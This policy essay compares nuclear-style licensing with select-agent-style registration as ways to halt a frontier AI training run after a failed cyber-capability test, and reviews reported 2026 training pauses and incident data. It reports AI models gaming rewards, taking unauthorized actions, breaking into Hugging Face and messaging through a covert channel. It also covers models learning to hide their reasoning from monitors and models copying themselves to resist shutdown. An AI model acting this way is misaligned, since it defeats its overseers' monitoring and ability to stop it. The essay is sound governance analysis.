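A company plans a 60-day training run on 100,000 Blackwell chips, which would perform about 5 × 10^26 operations. By day 30 the run has reached reinforcement learning, in which many copies of the model attempt tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. Every ten days, the company tests whether the latest checkpoint can break into well-protected computer systems without human help. On day 20 the checkpoint completed 12% of the test tasks. At noon on day 30, with about $216 million already spent on chips, the new checkpoint completes 45%, which is above the legal maximum of 40%.

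### Under a nuclear-style license

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* pairs a reactor's safety limit with a lower setting at which automatic equipment must act to correct the problem before the reactor reaches the limit. The company's license copies this arrangement. A score of 20% requires daily tests, and a score above 40% stops the run. Because the company was testing only every ten days, the model passed both thresholds between two tests.

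At noon the training software stops the run without waiting for an official. It saves a last checkpoint, ends every task that copies of the model are working on and cuts off the copies' network access. Freezing the weights would not be enough, because copies with software tools could keep using those tools.

By 1 p.m. the company has told the agency's duty officer the score, which test produced it, and where every copy of the checkpoint is stored. A resident inspector confirms that the run has stopped. The weights remain in the chips' memory, as heat remains in a reactor during hot shutdown.

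One reactor specification in the NRC's files required the operator to go to hot shutdown immediately and reach cold shutdown within the next 36 hours unless it corrected the fault. The AI company likewise has until midnight the next day to show the test was faulty. If it can't, it must clear the weights from the chips and encrypt every copy, with the company and the inspector each holding part of the key. It can then use the chips for other permitted work, which saves some of the $7.2 million a day they cost.

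To restart, a reactor owner must find the cause, record how it will prevent a recurrence and get the Commission's authorization. The AI company would have trouble with the second step because nothing has malfunctioned, and the model has become good at what the training rewarded. The company could try to convince the agency that its security is now strong enough for a model with this ability. Or it could return to the day-20 checkpoint and change the training, although a model that keeps improving at programming will probably improve at hacking too.

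### Under a select-agent-style registration

Now suppose the company holds a registration for one data center, one model and a set of activities. Producing a model that scores above 40% is on the list of experiments that need prior approval. The company did not apply for approval because it expected a score of about 30%.

A pathogen researcher usually knows beforehand that an experiment needs approval, because the experiments listed in the eCFR involve deliberate changes, such as adding drug resistance to a bacterium. An AI developer cannot be as sure before a training run, so the AI list would work better if it also named training methods, such as rewarding a model for breaking into computers.

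Nothing stops the run automatically at noon. The company's responsible official has to halt it and call the agency. Agency scientists study the results overnight, and two directors sign a suspension letter the next morning. This timeline is optimistic, since the laboratory suspended in February 2021 received its letter four weeks after the inspection.

The Code of Federal Regulations requires a suspended laboratory to stop all use of its agents. A similar rule for models would bar the company from running the checkpoint even to find out why it scored so high, so the letter would need an exception for supervised testing. Laboratories must also do a complete inventory after a theft or loss, when a collection moves, and when a lead researcher arrives or leaves. The company would likewise have to count its copies of the model, including checkpoints, backups and anything it had sent to outside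 testers.

Keeping the checkpoint requires separate permission. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Restricted Experiments Guidance* tells laboratories to apply in writing to possess the product of a restricted experiment, unless they created it before December 4, 2012. An AI statute would need a similar cutoff date, or developers could be illegally holding models they had trained before it passed. The agency could let the company keep the checkpoint in secure storage, move it to a government facility or order its deletion.

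To resume, the company submits a written request with evidence, and the agency answers in writing and can attach conditions. The company would need approval before moving the run to another data center. The day-20 checkpoint passed its test, so it is not a restricted product, but ten more days of training from it would recreate the model that failed. So the suspension would also have to cover further training from earlier checkpoints.

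The nuclear-style license stops the run faster, and the select-agent-style registration gives the agency more control over what the run produced. Congress could combine an automatic stop with a separate permission to keep the checkpoint.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in 2026

Something similar happened at OpenAI in August 2026, without a federal agency in charge. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes tests of Astra, a then-unreleased model. After a few days of results, OpenAI concluded on August 6 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The next day, OpenAI announced that it was pausing any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Perez points out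 that other development continued.

OpenAI had also been tightening its controls since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. The company held back its largest planned run for longer while it trained smaller models to check its safeguards. It restarted the large run on August 28, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), and announced four days later that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI judged that stronger security and alignment training were enough to let work continue on a model that met the threshold, a decision that an agency would have made under either federal model.

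OpenAI also adopted a rule that a license could copy. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Fortune (2026) described the pause that follows if they cannot as automatic, but OpenAI's account says only that staff are "expected to pause the activity". The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

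Anthropic's experience suggests that an automatic pause would be safer. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use. In February, the company discarded three days of training after a model began gaming its rewards, then resumed from a checkpoint that had not learned to do so. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks and required each repaired task to pass a new review.

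After its own security incidents came to light in July, Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It has since resumed most of that work under new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Perez notes that Anthropic did not disclose the February rollback or the April freeze at the time. An agency with reporting rules could have asked within days whether other developers had the same problem.

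### Chips, fissile material and pathogens

Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. The comparison works well for the hardware. At about 2 kilowatts per chip including cooling, the imaginary company's data center would draw roughly 200 megawatts, which it could not hide from its electricity supplier. Belfield estimated that the largest run feasible by 2030 would need tens of millions of H100-class chips and 5 gigawatts, about as much power as the largest nuclear plants produce.

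*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, reports that relatively few large data centers still hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. Inspectors could therefore start with a manageable number of sites. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt to frontier development.

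The comparison breaks down once training has produced a model.

| | How someone gets more | How an inspector detects a loss | What is left after a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Enriching uranium or running a reactor | Weighing and measuring stocks | Material under guard |
| Pathogens | Growing them from a trace | Counting vials, which can miss a small theft | Live samples in a freezer |
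| AI chips | Buying them from a few makers | Counting chips and checking power use | Hardware that can do other work |
| Model weights | Copying a file | Checking access logs and network traffic | A working model |

### Weights after a halt

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett points out that a few chips can run it afterwards. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Ordinary training also spreads copies of the weights across many chips, and nobody has found a way to prove to an outsider that a developer has deleted them all. Even a company whose logs looked complete might have extracted a copy by measuring signals the chips give off, and it could do so more easily than a thief could.

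American regulators already order companies to delete models, but they rely on the companies' word. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission told Everalbum, a photo storage company, to destroy algorithms it had developed from users' faces without proper consent. According to Perez, the company had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. The threat of a perjury charge may be enough to deter a photo storage company from lying, but a frontier developer would have far more to gain from secretly keeping a copy.

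The best available answer is to encrypt the weights and limit outgoing data from the first day of training, so that a halt does not depend on deleting copies afterwards. After a failed test, the agency could also monitor what the developer runs on its other chips. Barnett considers such monitoring the minimum, but the developer might have removed a copy before it began, so he concludes that governments should prevent the training of such models rather than try to contain them.

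### Runs that split up or move abroad

A developer could try to avoid a halt by spreading its training run over many small sites. Researchers keep improving distributed training, which links separate clusters over long distances. If the law counted all the compute used to produce a set of weights, such a run would require a license, but inspectors would still have to find it. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitoring smaller clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers. Each option has drawbacks. For example, monitoring smaller clusters would affect more harmless users, and a skilled developer might disguise its transfers.

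Better algorithms would make the search harder. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a single consumer chip could eventually train a dangerous model, monitoring data centers would achieve little. He therefore thinks a halt of more than a few months would require some limits on research. In the United States, those limits would face free-speech objections that a halt to computation mostly avoids.

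A developer could also send a checkpoint to a data center abroad. Congress could forbid American companies to resume a halted run anywhere, as it forbids Americans to develop atomic weapons abroad, but it would have much less power over a foreign company that obtained the weights. One remedy is to build controls into the chips. Barnett proposes requiring new chips to report their location securely in order to work. Perez describes a stronger version, in which processors stop unless someone periodically renews their authorization. A chip smuggled abroad would stop when its authorization expired. The merits of this system would depend on who granted the renewals and on whether a technical failure could shut down a hospital's computers along with a dangerous run. It would also not cover the millions of chips that companies have already bought.

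A domestic halt might only let a rival country take the lead, so Barnett wants an agreement between the United States and China, with inspections that each side can trust. He points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He concedes that governments may refuse to let inspectors into military data centers.

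Barnett sorts these dangers by how easily governments could reverse them. He classes a failure of chip monitoring as reversible and the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse. He considers it almost impossible to undo algorithmic progress or the creation of a "catastrophically dangerous" model. But he defines such a model so broadly that the term includes any model someone could modify to help build a harmful one, which might cover some existing systems. He gives no probabilities, so his paper is more useful for deciding which safeguards to build first than for estimating how much time remains.

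### What a failed test proves

The company in the illustration would probably dispute its 45% score and might say that the model had seen the answers during training. OpenAI had the same worry after Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than its predecessor and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported. A license could require the developer or the agency to keep a similar test in reserve so they could settle such a dispute within the 36 hours.

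A passing score can also mislead. After the July incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Training can also make the tests less reliable. The company had accidentally trained some models on their chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read for signs of bad intentions. Such training can teach a model to hide its reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that errors like this can make evaluations radically misleading, although developers may rely on those evaluations to decide when to pause.

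Barnett concludes that governments should act early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. But an agency that halted every run whose dangers it could not rule out would halt many safe ones and lose support. A fairer rule would set stricter requirements for longer stops. A single failed test could justify a pause of a few days, but for a longer pause the agency would have to repeat the test and publish a finding.

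### What the incident record shows

Perez tested whether AI systems that cause harm usually keep running because nobody has the authority to stop them or because nobody has the means. He developed his method on 80 of the 1,480 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near misses. He then had two AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. He resolved their disagreements under rules set in advance, and decided the cases involving physical harm or autonomous systems himself. He then dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm.

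In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nothing interrupted the system. Institutions stopped it in most of the other 241. Companies withdrew their own products in 76 cases, agencies or executives issued orders in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off service in 34. A built-in technical cutoff worked in only 32.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, there was a means of stopping the system but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but something needed for it was missing. The table sorts those 632 by type of harm, then by how independently the system acted.

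| | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System that only produces outputs | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System that assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| System that acts largely on its own | 5 | 30 | 14% |

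Overall, authority was missing in 506 of the 632 cases, which supports giving an agency a stop power. But the last row suggests that authority would often be useless against autonomous systems unless someone had built a way to stop them. That row is small, and only six of its 30 technical gaps involved software agents, while most of the others involved vehicles and robots.

The study has other weaknesses, most of which Perez acknowledges. The database collects things that went wrong, so it probably misses many systems that someone stopped in time. The two AI coders agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of cases. When Perez rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which they had agreed, he changed the coding of five. He also classified deepfakes and similar content as lacking legal authority, which raises the total for that category. Because the database covers systems already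 in use, it provides little direct evidence about training runs.

His survey of forty governance instruments is more relevant to a halt in training. Seven of them have binding stop provisions, but only three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, address a system in operation. The company using the system controls the EU's "stop button", and no public authority can press it. None of the forty covers the servers, chips or power supply. California's bill SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a training run, the resulting model and every derivative they controlled, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

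### Systems that resist

An AI system might work to avoid being shut down, which a reactor or a freezer of select agents cannot do. Perez found only two incidents of resistance among the 1,213, both weak examples. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept returning to a political topic despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened after the database snapshot he used, is better evidence. OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a channel they were not supposed to have, so stopping one agent would have left the others working.

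Barnett considers a worse case, in which a model copies itself to new servers and adapts to shutdown attempts. He cites a RAND report on extreme responses, including using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics and trying to shut down the global internet. Even those might fail, since some data centers have shielding.

A regulator has much better options while the model is still inside its developer's data center. Perez recommends that the mechanism for stopping an agent work independently of the agent, which should play no part in deciding whether a command is valid. The mechanism must also check who sent the command, or an attacker could use it to shut down a competitor. In the illustration, the inspector would want a network switch that the model could not reach through software. Disconnecting the network before cutting the power would contain the model and preserve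 the logs, which a sudden loss of power might corrupt. Since the developer, a cloud company and a utility may each control part of the system, the agency should make them rehearse the shutdown together before the run begins.
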